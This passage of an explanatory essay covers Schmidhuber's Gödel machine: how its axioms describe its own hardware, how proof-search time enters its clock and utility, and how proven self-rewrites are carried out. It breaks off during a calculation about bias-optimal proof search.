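# The Gödel machine's axioms about its own hardware and proof-search time, and what its optimality theorem guarantees

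## What a Gödel machine is and why the time it spends thinking matters

A Gödel machine is a computer program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving from its axioms that the rewrite will raise its utility, a number that measures how well it is achieving its goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a mathematical formula that refers to itself. The machine can similarly prove statements about its own behaviour, including how long it spends searching for proofs, because its axioms describe the computer it runs on, its initial code and the computing resources each instruction uses.

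The time an agent spends thinking matters whenever its surroundings do not stop while it thinks. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. An agent still perfecting its route to the supermarket at 8.31 is too late to buy food, and would have done better to leave at once with a mediocre plan. To work this out for itself, the agent must be able to take into account that its own reasoning takes time, and the standard theories of ideal agents give it no way to do so.

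### Ideal agents that think for free

The best-known of these theories is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that acts in numbered cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. The environment is unknown, so the agent considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. AIXI is incomputable, and even restricted versions of it tend to need impractical amounts of computation for each action.

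AIXI's reward doesn't depend on how long its computation takes. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (the usual abstract model of a computer) that take turns: the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a reply, and the agent reads the reply. These turns have no set duration, so the environment would not change while AIXI computed, even if it took a million years to choose one action.

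Hutter deliberately left computation time out of AIXI. He counts separating it from data efficiency (how few observations an agent needs) among the key insights behind the theory. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. The rule for decrypting is short, so AIXI needs very little information to learn it. Applying the rule without the factors is extremely slow, but the theory ignores that time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that an environment with a short description can still take enormous work to predict, and that AIXI's ideal policy doesn't account for that work. This is defensible in a definition of the upper limit of intelligence, but an agent can't use that definition to decide when to stop thinking.

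Hutter also built computable relatives of AIXI, and these do have running times. The trouble is where the cost of finding proofs ends up. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, presents an algorithm that Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH. Given a well-specified problem, such as multiplying two matrices, it divides its computing time three ways. A tenth goes on listing all possible proofs in order of length and picking out those that establish that some program solves the problem within some time bound. Another tenth goes on working out what those bounds come to for the input at hand. The remaining 80% runs whichever program currently has the lowest bound. For any program $p$ that provably solves the problem within time $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, HSEARCH needs at most

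$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the bound itself, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on $x$. So if somebody could in principle prove that a much faster way to multiply matrices exists, HSEARCH would be within a factor of about five of it on large enough matrices, without anyone having discovered the method. (Schmidhuber credits HSEARCH with a factor just above 1. The 2002 paper has 5, which Hutter could bring down only to a little over 4.)

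The time spent searching for proofs is included in $c_p$. Computer scientists usually describe running times in O() notation, which records how the time grows with the size of the input and drops constants such as $c_p$, although the computer still has to run those steps. Hutter estimates $c_p$ at $40 \cdot 2^{L+1}$ multiplied by a term that grows with the square of $L$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the proof about $p$. For a proof of 1,000 bits, roughly 125 characters of plain text, the first part alone exceeds $10^{302}$ steps. Hutter warns that O() notation can badly mislead, since $10^{42}$ also counts as O(1).

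AIXI(t,l), Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, has the same problem in a form that matters more for agents. Before its first action, it writes out every string of $L$ bits and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits. In each cycle of interaction with the world, it then runs all the surviving programs, at most $2^l$ of them, for up to $t$ steps each, and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. The set-up takes time of order $L^2 \cdot 2^L$, because there are $2^L$ strings and checking one takes about $L^2$ steps. Hutter's earlier *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* has the same figure; Schmidhuber gives $L \cdot 2^L$, but the difference is negligible next to the exponential factor. Each later cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Hutter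 concedes that the set-up takes far longer than all the later cycles combined for any reasonable lifetime. AIXI(t,l) therefore does nearly all its thinking before its life begins, when the time spent cannot reduce its reward.

Schmidhuber objects that both algorithms have fixed proof searchers. Whatever else they speed up, they can never speed up the proof search, so the enormous constant remains. A guarantee that takes effect only after $10^{302}$ cycles is useless to an agent that will run for $10^{20}$.

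### The parts of the machine

The Gödel machine moves the proof search into the agent's lifetime and lets the agent rewrite the searcher itself. Schmidhuber released the first version as a technical report on 25 September 2003, eight months after Hutter's survey of AIXI, and revised it in October and December 2003, December 2004 and December 2006. The journal version, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), keeps the same parts and central theorem. One of its few changes is that the utility formula adds up rewards to the actual end of the machine's life instead of the expected end.

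The machine has a single lifetime of $T$ cycles, and $T$ may be unknown in advance. In each cycle, the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which changes the machine's memory and possibly the environment. The environment can also change during that cycle. The machine and the environment don't take turns, and time passes whatever the machine is doing.

Two programs share the computer at the start. One is the solver, which acts on the environment and earns reward. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm and isn't expected to be good. Schmidhuber suggests that even AIXI(t,l) could be used. The other is the proof searcher, which goes through proof techniques, small programs that output a proof. Hutter's algorithms instead go through proofs one by one in order of length, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Because a short program can print a very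 long proof, searching through proof techniques can find some long proofs much sooner. Proof techniques may also read any part of the machine's memory, including the searcher's own code.

Two further pieces of memory, switchprog and switchbit, connect the searcher to the rest of the machine. Switchprog holds a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite if it ran. Switchbit is a single bit that starts at 0, and setting it to 1 commits the machine to running switchprog.

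The last ingredient is the utility, which is typically the reward the machine can expect to collect from the present cycle to the end of its lifetime. Searching for proofs uses up some of that lifetime. The designer can choose other measures, such as reward in the worst case. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine must settle whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the reward is $1/t$, where $t$ is the time it takes to produce and verify its first proof. An hour of deliberation therefore increases the reward only if it shortens the search by more than an hour.

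The machine requires a proof before it adopts a new strategy, rather than trying the strategy out, because it has only one lifetime. The full value of a strategy is clear only at the end, so a fair test of a single candidate would take the whole lifetime. With a proof, the machine can predict the outcome of a test without running it, and a finished proof is quick to check.

### One rewrite, from search to execution

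Suppose a subroutine in the proof searcher could be replaced by one that does the same job in half the time. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that the replacement is worthwhile, because making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's long lifetime and the benefit lasts.

The searcher starts a proof technique, which writes into switchprog a small program that would overwrite the old subroutine with the new one. The technique then builds a proof line by line. Each reasoning step either copies in an axiom or applies a rule of logic to earlier lines, and a separate instruction can add a reading of the machine's own memory. The goal is to derive the target theorem, which states that at some named cycle, say number 5,000,000, utility will be higher with switchbit at 1 than with switchbit at 0. Leaving the bit at 0 means that the old program carries on, including its search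 for other rewrites.

When the technique reaches what may be the target theorem, it calls a routine named check(), which looks at the last line of the proof. If the line has the right form, check() compares the named cycle, 5,000,000, with the clock, because finding the proof took time and even a valid proof can come too late to use. If the clock already reads 5,000,010, or too few cycles remain to set switchbit, the search goes on. Otherwise, check() sets switchbit to 1, keeps reading the clock until cycle 5,000,000 has passed, and transfers control to switchprog. No other instruction can set switchbit or start switchprog.

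From that point switchprog can overwrite almost everything, apart from memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the incoming observations. Here it replaces one subroutine, and the machine resumes with a faster searcher. It could also have deleted the searcher. Schmidhuber accepts that deleting it would sometimes be the right choice, for instance when all the reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible.

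### Proofs that are valid and wrong

Everything in that sequence depends on what the machine can prove. An axiom is a statement that a formal system accepts without proof. A proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, from "if this bit is 0, the next instruction runs" and "this bit is 0", a rule called modus ponens yields "the next instruction runs". Checking a proof means checking that every line is an axiom or follows by a rule, without checking whether the axioms are true.

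A system is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms, and sound if everything that follows from them is true. A sound system must be consistent, because one half of any contradiction is false, but a consistent system need not be sound. Suppose a machine's axioms state that copying a block of memory takes one cycle, when on its actual chip it takes three. It follows from these axioms that a thousand copies take a thousand cycles, which is false. The axioms are still consistent, because they correctly describe a possible computer that copies a block in one cycle.

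A machine with this error could prove that a rewrite full of copying operations would be beneficial, install it, and end up worse off, even though every step of the proof was valid. The machine might also soon become inconsistent. Schmidhuber's machine can add a reading of its memory to a proof as a new line, and a reading taken halfway through a copy could contradict the axiom. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove any target theorem, including one for a ruinous rewrite.

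An opposite limitation comes from Gödel's own work. A consistent system with workable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine may therefore have an excellent rewrite in switchprog and never act on it, because no proof of its value exists or because the shortest proof is too long to find within the machine's lifetime. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems too quick, since people often adopt improvements based on trials and experience, but his reply does make clear that the design gives up improvements it cannot prove.

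Besides leaving out the time spent thinking, AIXI has no way to model itself as part of the world. It considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a report Hutter co-wrote. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contrasts real agents, which are parts of their environments, with the usual assumption that agent and environment are separate and exchange actions and observations through channels. The Gödel machine has axioms about its own hardware and code, which seem to address both gaps. Schmidhuber also proved, assuming only that the axioms are consistent, that the machine's rewrites are what he calls globally optimal. The questions are whether the machine's model of the world really includes its own running and, if it does, what the theorem actually guarantees.

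## How the machine's hardware and program are written into its axioms

To prove anything about how it runs, the machine needs a mathematical description of the computer it runs on. Schmidhuber begins with the state $s$, a string of bits that encodes everything in the machine at one moment. It includes the solver, the proof searcher, the unfinished proof, switchprog and switchbit, the latest input from the environment, and the processor's registers (small, fast stores used while carrying out instructions). Programs and data sit in the same string, so a statement about the program is a statement about some of its bits. For example, $s_{7:9}(1) = \text{'010'}$ means that bits 7 to 9 are 010 at cycle 1.

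The environment has a state too, $Env$, about which the machine may know very little. A fixed rule $F$, the transition function, determines what the hardware does in each cycle:

$$s(t) = F(s(t-1),\, Env(t-1))$$

The machine's state at cycle $t$ therefore depends only on its own state and the environment's state one cycle earlier. If the hardware is a Turing machine, $F$ is the table that gives the next move for each combination of internal state and symbols under the heads. If it is a microprocessor, $F$ describes the effect of every instruction the chip can execute. The machine can rewrite its programs, but every rewrite follows $F$, which does not change.

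### Six classes of axiom

A proof is made of statements, so the designer has to express $F$ as statements. These are the hardware axioms, one of six classes of axioms in Schmidhuber's system.

| Class | What the axioms describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How parts of $s$, other than the inputs, change from one cycle to the next | Unless the program jumps, the instruction pointer rises by 1 |
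| Reward | What instructions and actions cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11 |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on the machine's earlier outputs | The environment follows some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and the handling of bit strings | The standard laws of probability |
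| Initial state | The contents of $s$ at cycle 1, including the starting program | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 at cycle 1 |
| Utility | The machine's overall goal | Expected reward from now to the end of life |

The designer needs to know far more for some classes of axioms than for others. The environment axioms can be very weak, as in the table, or strong enough to determine every future input. The initial state axioms can be incomplete, because many theorems about the machine's behaviour hold regardless of the values of some starting bits. The hardware axioms are exact and certain, at least in the basic design.

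The uncertainty axioms let the machine combine exact knowledge of itself with vague knowledge of its surroundings. In one of Schmidhuber's example theorems, if certain bits of the state and the input have particular values at some cycle, another part of the input has a probability above 0.998 of being 011011 at some point in the next 15,597 cycles.

### Deriving one step

The instruction pointer is the register that holds the address of the instruction to run next. Schmidhuber gives this axiom for it in the 2009 version:

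$$\forall t\,\forall n: [(n < 2^{64}-1) \wedge (n > 0) \wedge (t > 1) \wedge (t < T) \wedge (\mathrm{string2num}(s_{1:64}(t)) = n) \wedge (s_{65}(t) = \text{'0'})]$$
$$\rightarrow (\mathrm{string2num}(s_{1:64}(t+1)) = n+1)$$

The symbols $\forall t\,\forall n$ mean "for every cycle $t$ and every number $n$", $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if the conditions before it hold, then". This imaginary chip keeps its pointer in the first 64 bits of the state, $s_{1:64}$, which string2num converts into a number. Bit 65 is a flag, and 0 means that the program is not about to jump to another address. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is $2^{64}-1$, so the condition $n < 2^{64}-1$ leaves room to add 1. The condition $t < T$ means that the machine's life has not ended. The whole formula means that if the machine is still running and no jump is due, the pointer goes up by 1.

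Suppose the proof already establishes that at cycle 5,000 the pointer holds 1,024, bit 65 is 0, and the machine's lifetime exceeds 5,000 cycles. The proof technique substitutes 5,000 for $t$ and 1,024 for $n$. The conditions on size follow by arithmetic, so everything in the square brackets holds, and modus ponens gives a new line stating that at cycle 5,001 the pointer holds 1,025.

Going one cycle further takes more work, because the proof needs the value of bit 65 at cycle 5,001, which depends on what the instruction at address 1,024 did. The proof technique must derive which instruction is stored there, perhaps from the initial state axioms, and then apply the hardware axiom for that type of instruction. A proof can follow a program this way as long as the inputs are known, but each cycle of the program takes several lines of proof, and each line takes many cycles to write. To reason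 about long stretches of its future, the machine needs general results, such as a theorem that a certain loop always finishes within 500 cycles.

### How a program can contain its own description

The initial state axioms describe the starting program and are also part of it. Schmidhuber points out in two sentences that this is possible because software may include a program that can print the software. The starting program therefore doesn't need to contain a full copy of its own text, which would have to contain another copy, and so on forever.

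An instruction in English shows how this can work:

*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The instruction quotes only half of its own text and produces the rest by using that half twice.

Self-printing programs use the same trick. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) splits one into two parts, Alice and Bob. Alice is an instruction to print Bob's text. Bob takes any text and prints an instruction to print that text, followed by the text itself. When Bob receives Alice's output, Bob prints Alice and then Bob's text, which together make up the complete program. Alice has to store Bob's text, but Bob can work out Alice's text from it, so neither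 needs an endless series of copies.

The general result behind this is Kleene's second recursion theorem. As *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) explains, the theorem guarantees that any acceptable programming language has programs that can refer to their own text. One such program prints its own text, and another outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise.

The Gödel machine also doesn't have to store its initial state axioms one by one. A memory of a million bits contains about half a trillion different stretches, and each has an axiom stating its contents at cycle 1. The instruction get-axiom takes a number and generates the axiom with that number, so a routine that can reproduce the starting bits is enough to generate all of these axioms. While the starting program is still in memory, the routine could read the bits there. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and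 minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses the same shortcut in a construction of tiles that simulate themselves, where the program moves its reading head to where its own text is written and reads the bit it needs. The programmer can write that instruction before finishing the rest of the text, because it is the same whatever the bit turns out to be.

### Description, simulation and prediction

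A machine with a complete description of itself may still be unable to predict what it will do. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. But he adds that the theory doesn't make the system omniscient. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, even given the program's full text.

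A program can run a description of itself, which is called self-simulation. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) construct a program that simulates its own source code on a virtual machine inside itself. They prove that programs of this kind are equivalent to the Gödel machine, under a notion of equivalence that compares their rewrites. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) extends the idea to the universe and argues that if computers can simulate the laws of physics, our universe could be a simulation that we ourselves are running.

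A machine can simulate itself without needing infinitely many nested simulations, because each simulation runs far behind the one that contains it. If simulating one cycle takes 100 cycles, then after a million cycles the simulated machine has reached cycle 10,000, the simulation inside it has reached cycle 100, and the one inside that has reached cycle 1. A machine that simulates itself this way therefore learns only what it did long ago and can't use the simulation to predict what it will do next.

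To predict itself, a machine must get a result sooner than it would by simply running, and no method can always do this. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) considers programs that must answer yes or no within a time limit $T$, with silence counting as no. If a method could work out any such program's answer within $T$, one could write a program that applies the method to itself and gives the opposite answer. Reversing the answer takes almost no time, so this program would also meet the limit, and the method would be wrong about it. Any general method that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than $T$.

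Calude, Campbell and colleagues, in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, reach a similar conclusion without a contrary program. If a universal computer could reproduce every computation faster than the original, it could produce a given output faster than its own fastest way of producing it, which is a contradiction.

These results rule out a universal shortcut for self-prediction, so a Gödel machine can't count on a quick way to foresee everything its own proof search will produce. It can still predict itself in many particular cases. For example, it may be able to prove that a subroutine always finishes within 500 cycles, or that a replacement takes half as long, without running either. To justify a rewrite, it only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, and it can sometimes do that without calculating either one.

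### Observations as theorems

Deriving a result can take longer than computing it, so the machine can also read its own state directly. The instruction state2theorem(m, n) reads bits $m$ to $n$ of the state and adds their contents to the proof as a theorem with a time attached, without deriving them from the starting program. Schmidhuber justifies this on the grounds that the computation so far has already shown the theorem to be true. Proofs can therefore use inputs from the environment, which the machine usually can't derive in advance, and the results of programs it has already run.

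In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls state2theorem(6, 9) at cycle 7,770,000 and gets back the theorem

$$s_{6:9}(7775555) = \text{'1001'}$$

The time in the theorem is 5,555 cycles after the call because the instruction must first check that it can safely read the bits and then read the clock, which keeps advancing during the reading. If the theorem used the time of the call, it would describe a moment before the machine had read the bits. Each cycle could in principle yield a whole set of theorems about the state, but each observation takes many cycles, so the machine will never record most of them.

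The theorem is true only if the bits stay the same from when the machine reads them until the cycle named in the theorem. The stored input meets this condition more easily because it changes only after a program requests a new one. But the instruction pointer changes with every instruction, including those of state2theorem itself, so its value is out of date before state2theorem can report it. The routine's temporary variables also change as it runs. To avoid false theorems, state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits might change while the rest of its code runs. If they might, it adds nothing to the proof.

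There are two partial remedies. The hardware could periodically copy its fast registers into a reserved part of memory, where the machine could read values that were recently correct. The machine can also deduce some values that it can't read. Suppose the reading routine starts with the pointer at 2,000 and runs for 300 cycles without a jump. The axiom for the pointer then implies that the pointer held 2,150 after 150 cycles. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine may be unable to deduce the values of some other variables.

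He compares these limits with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he describes as the impossibility of precisely measuring certain physical quantities, since the measurement affects them. The resemblance is fairly loose. Svozil points out that in classical physics a measurement can in principle disturb its object as little as one likes, as when a very light pendulum is used to observe a very heavy one linked to it. In quantum physics an observer must exchange at least one quantum with the object, so the disturbance has a minimum size. A computer's memory is much closer to the classical case. The pointer is hard to read only because the reading routine needs to use it, and the machine can often work out the exact value by reasoning.

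A closer parallel is the theorem in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system is deterministic. A rough version for computers follows from counting. A memory of $N$ bits has $2^N$ possible states. A record that takes up only part of the memory has fewer possible values, so some different states must leave identical records. The Gödel machine can read many parts of itself, but it can't store a complete snapshot of its present state and still have room for the program that took it.

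This theorem rules out an observer that could identify its whole state, whatever that state is. A self-printing program doesn't conflict with the theorem, because its programmer wrote that particular text to describe itself.

### What the machine is told about its hardware

Calude and colleagues trace a related distinction to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build copies of themselves. A finite system can contain a description of itself if someone outside supplies it, and can use that description to simulate itself. In general it can't obtain the description by inspecting itself, partly because no algorithm can reliably infer the rule behind a system from its behaviour.

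Before cycle 1, the designer gives the Gödel machine axioms that describe its hardware. The machine doesn't learn these axioms, and it couldn't easily do so later. If it observed its pointer rising by 1 a million times, it would have a million theorems about particular cycles, but no instruction would let it conclude that the pointer always behaves this way.

The machine can learn about its environment because the environment axioms can allow for many possible environments, and it can use its inputs and the laws of probability to judge between them. The basic design has only one description of the hardware, so the machine has no alternatives to compare. The machine may rewrite its axioms, for instance by adding theorems it has already proved to save time. But it first needs a proof from the existing axioms, which would include any false hardware axiom.

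Schmidhuber's texts contain an example of how an axiom can be false. The pointer rises by 64 in each cycle in the December 2003 version and by 1 in the 2009 version. Each version could describe some chip, but they can't both be true of the same one. Suppose a designer put the 2003 axiom into a machine with the 2009 chip. With the pointer at 1,024 in cycle 5,000, the machine would prove that it holds 1,088 in the next cycle, when it would hold 1,025. Its proofs about which instruction runs next would be wrong from then on.

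Schmidhuber writes that the proof instructions make it impossible to insert an incorrect theorem, but this holds only if the axioms are true. The check inside state2theorem prevents errors from bits that change during reading, but it can't detect a false axiom. If a stored copy of the pointer later contradicted the 2003 axiom, the machine would be inconsistent and have no procedure for deciding which to drop.

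Even a careful designer can't avoid the problem entirely, because real chips make occasional errors. The pointer axiom applies to every cycle, so a single fault makes it false. A chip that averages one error in $10^{15}$ cycles is very reliable, but at a billion cycles per second it would still make an error about every twelve days.

Schmidhuber's answer is to make the hardware axioms probabilistic. $F$ would then give a probability for each possible next state, and the machine would calculate expected values over its hardware's behaviour as it already does for the environment. It could no longer prove with certainty what it will do, but it might prove, for instance, that the pointer will hold 1,025 in the next cycle with a probability of at least $1 - 10^{-15}$. Schmidhuber considers this extension straightforward and perhaps the most realistic version of the design, since all physical hardware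 makes errors. It also prevents some contradictions, because an improbable observation doesn't contradict a theorem that it was improbable.

This deals well with random faults at a known rate. With an error rate of $10^{-15}$ per cycle, the chance of any fault in a billion cycles is at most one in a million, and many rewrites would be worth that risk. But the designer supplies the error rate as an axiom. If the real rate were $10^{-6}$, the machine would suffer about a thousand faults in those billion cycles, yet it could still prove that even one was extremely unlikely. It could therefore adopt a harmful rewrite based on a valid proof, just as it could with a false axiom in the deterministic design.

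A designer could go further and give the machine several possible descriptions of its hardware to judge between using its observations. The 2009 version already allows this for the environment, but Schmidhuber doesn't work it out for hardware or specify how check() should treat a target theorem that is only probably true. Having several descriptions would help only if one of them were close enough to the truth, and the machine would have to judge between them on the same chip whose reliability was in doubt. Some faults could also bypass the proofs. For example, an error in the instruction pointer could send the machine straight into switchprog when it had proved nothing about the program there.

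## How time spent searching for proofs enters the clock, the rewards and the utility

With correct hardware axioms, a Gödel machine can prove that one routine takes 500 cycles and another takes 1,000. The difference affects its decisions only if using more cycles changes its expected utility. It does, because the world keeps changing while the machine computes and the utility counts only the reward that the machine can still collect.

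### A clock that programs can't change

The machine's state includes a variable, *time*, that holds the number of the current cycle in binary. It starts at 1, and the hardware adds 1 in every cycle. Adding 1 can change many binary digits at once, as when 0111 becomes 1000, but on average it changes fewer than two, so updating the clock takes very little computation.

Programs can read the clock but can't write to it, and no rewrite can change this. This matters because the machine acts on theorems about particular cycles. If a faulty program could set the clock back by 10,000 cycles, the machine might carry out a rewrite long after the cycle for which it had proved the rewrite beneficial.

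The clock counts cycles, and Schmidhuber doesn't require them all to last equally long in physical time. A chip that slows down when it overheats still fits the description, so the machine can't work out the time of day from its clock alone. To reason about a shop that closes at 8.30 pm, it needs an axiom that relates cycles to minutes, or an input from an ordinary clock.

The environment's state, *Env*, also updates every cycle, but the machine receives the changes only when a program requests a new input. If the machine works on a proof for 10,000 cycles without requesting input, its information is 10,000 updates old by the end.

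### Counting the reward still to come

The designer can choose the utility function, but Schmidhuber's standard example, his equation (1), is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward that arrives in cycle $\tau$, and the sum runs from the current cycle to the last one, $T$. The expected value $E_\mu$ is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities under a distribution $\mu$. The vertical bar means "given", so the average covers futures that start from the present state of the machine and the environment.

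The machine may not know $\mu$, so in the 2009 version the axioms can specify a set of possible distributions instead of a single one. Schmidhuber gives an example theorem about a future input that holds for every distribution in the set. If proofs about utility also had to hold for every distribution, a larger set would make the machine safer against surprises but let it justify fewer rewrites.

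Suppose a machine receives a reward of exactly 1 in every cycle and runs for 1,000 cycles. Its utility is 1,000 at cycle 1 and 600 at cycle 401, because the first 400 cycles no longer count, including any time spent on proof search. The machine therefore compares two courses of action only by their future rewards. This is sensible, since no decision can recover the lost cycles, but it means a rewrite can be well worth making even if the machine gave up more reward searching for it than the rewrite will ever add.

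The 2003 version ends the sum at the expected end of the machine's life, which can give a different answer. Take a machine that receives a reward of 1 per cycle and is equally likely to live for 10 cycles or for 30. Its expected total reward is 20, and its expected lifetime is 20 cycles. The 2003 formula leaves out rewards after cycle 20, so it gives only 15, the average of 10 and 20. It would undervalue work that brings rewards only late in a long life, and proof search is often work of this kind.

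The machine's actions can also change $T$. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. It needs at least a litre of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. It dies when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at the latest. If this robot stands still for an hour to search for a proof, it uses up an hour of its life and may also shorten the rest, because it burns gasoline that it could have used to reach a depot.

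### Two ways to pay for a proof

The first loss from proof search is the reward that the machine misses while the computer runs the searcher instead of the solver. Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, writes that evaluating the utility automatically takes into account the computation used by all actions, including proof search. "Automatically" is fair for missed reward, because the hardware axioms imply how many cycles a piece of search will take, and each of those cycles leaves the solver one fewer in which to earn reward before $T$.

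AIXI(t,l), Hutter's time-limited agent, has an enormously long set-up phase, which O() notation hides but equation (1) takes into account. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that starts with AIXI(t,l) as its solver in a world where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. With simple enough axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

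Equation (1) can also favour a long period without reward. Schmidhuber describes a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years that might prove it worthwhile to spend 10 of them building itself faster hardware. If reward were proportional to computing speed, and the machine received none while building, the new hardware would need to be only about 11% faster to make up for the lost reward over the remaining 90 years.

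The second cost is explicit in the reward axioms, which can assign a cost to every hardware instruction and to physical actions such as moving a robot's arm. Suppose a battery-powered machine earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it sorts, and its designer sets the cost of each instruction at one millionth. A proof search of 5 million instructions then cancels the reward from 5 parcels, even if the machine runs it at night, when it has no parcels to sort and so misses no reward.

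Equation (1) has no separate term for instruction costs, so they count only if the designer subtracts them from $r(\tau)$ or chooses another utility formula. Subtracting a cost for electricity adds something the utility doesn't already include. Subtracting one for the machine's time would count the same loss twice, because the utility already reflects the reward missed during that time.

A reward axiom can be worded so that a machine loses no reward by spending time on proof search. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms adds 3 to the total reward for every cycle in which a certain two-bit input is 11. If that input changes only when a program requests a new one, a machine that receives 11 once can stop requesting inputs and collect 3 in every remaining cycle, whatever else it does, even if it searches for proofs for the rest of its life. The designer presumably wanted to reward the event that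 produced the 11, and would need an axiom that counts each new input once.

### The shop that closes at 8.30

Schmidhuber's supermarket example shows how a deadline enters the machine's reasoning. Suppose that the agent with the empty fridge does not usually shop in the evening, runs at 1,000 cycles per second, and reaches cycle 10,000,000 at 8 pm. The shops close at 8.30, which is cycle 11,800,000. If the walk takes 15 minutes, the agent must leave by 8.15, which is cycle 10,900,000.

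Suppose the searcher could prove by 8.06 that leaving at once by the usual road is better than staying at home. It could also find a route that saves two minutes, but the proof would take until 8.20. An agent that waited for the second proof would arrive at 8.33, after a 13-minute walk, and go hungry. The axioms need no special rule about deadlines to account for this. If they correctly describe the closing time, the walk and the value of food, it is false that setting off at 8.20 leads to a meal, and a machine with sound axioms can't prove it.

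Schmidhuber recommends a small rewrite in such cases. The machine should change its policy just enough to get the agent out of the door. It can improve the details of the route and the plans for tomorrow later. A small rewrite is also often easier to prove useful than a complete one, because the proof has to cover fewer consequences.

### From a finished proof to a running program

Even the proof about leaving at once takes time to find, so it can't be about the moment when the search begins. The target theorem has to refer to a later cycle, which Schmidhuber writes as $t_1$.

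Suppose a proof technique starts at 8.05, when the clock reads 10,300,000. Its estimated running time is about 50,000 cycles, so it adds a margin and sets $t_1$ to 10,360,000 (8.06). It finishes at cycle 10,340,000 and calls check(), which takes, say, 2,000 cycles to recognise the target theorem. About 18,000 cycles remain before $t_1$, so the test for enough remaining time succeeds, and check() sets switchbit.

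Next, check() waits until the clock has passed $t_1$ before it hands control to switchprog. The theorem is about a machine whose switchbit is 1 at cycle 10,360,000, and the 18-second wait ensures that the actual machine is in that situation. The proof must also account for the time switchprog takes to run, which comes out of the remaining lifetime.

Choosing $t_1$ is risky. If the technique had chosen 10,341,000, the test would have failed, and the machine couldn't have used its valid proof. If it had chosen 10,800,000, the agent would have stood in the hall for more than seven minutes. A technique can reduce the risk by first proving a general result, for example that leaving is worthwhile at any cycle up to 10,900,000, and then filling in $t_1$ at the last moment. Schmidhuber notes that some techniques can work whenever they start, because they read the clock and calculate a suitable $t_1$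 from it.

Setting switchbit is also irreversible. If the agent learns during the 18 seconds that the shop has closed early, the handover still goes ahead, although a designer could write switchprog to check the latest input first. The original proof may already have allowed for a small chance of early closing, but a later $t_1$ uses more cycles and also leaves more time for the situation to change.

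### How the first searcher divides its time

Whether the agent has a proof by 8.06 depends on how the searcher looks for one. Schmidhuber suggests bias-optimal proof search (BIOPS) as the initial searcher. It adapts universal search, a method Leonid Levin published in 1973 for finding a program that solves a given problem when a solution is easy to check. This suits proof search because proofs are easy to check.

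BIOPS begins with a probability $P(w)$ for every proof technique $w$, which represents the designer's initial bias about which techniques are promising. It then searches in phases $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ In phase $i$, it runs every technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps each. If a technique stops or runs out of steps without a successful call to check(), BIOPS undoes the technique's changes to memory and moves on to the next one.

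A technique with $P(w) = 10^{-5}$ first runs in phase 17, because $2^{-17}$ is the first of these thresholds below $10^{-5}$. It gets one step in that phase, and its allowance doubles with each phase, to 10 steps in phase 20 and 671 in phase 26. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, it succeeds in phase 27, when it gets 1,342.

The probabilities of all the techniques add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps in total. All the phases up to the 27th together take at most

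$$2^1 + 2^2 + \dots + 2^{27} = 2^{28} - 2 = 268{,}435{,}454$$

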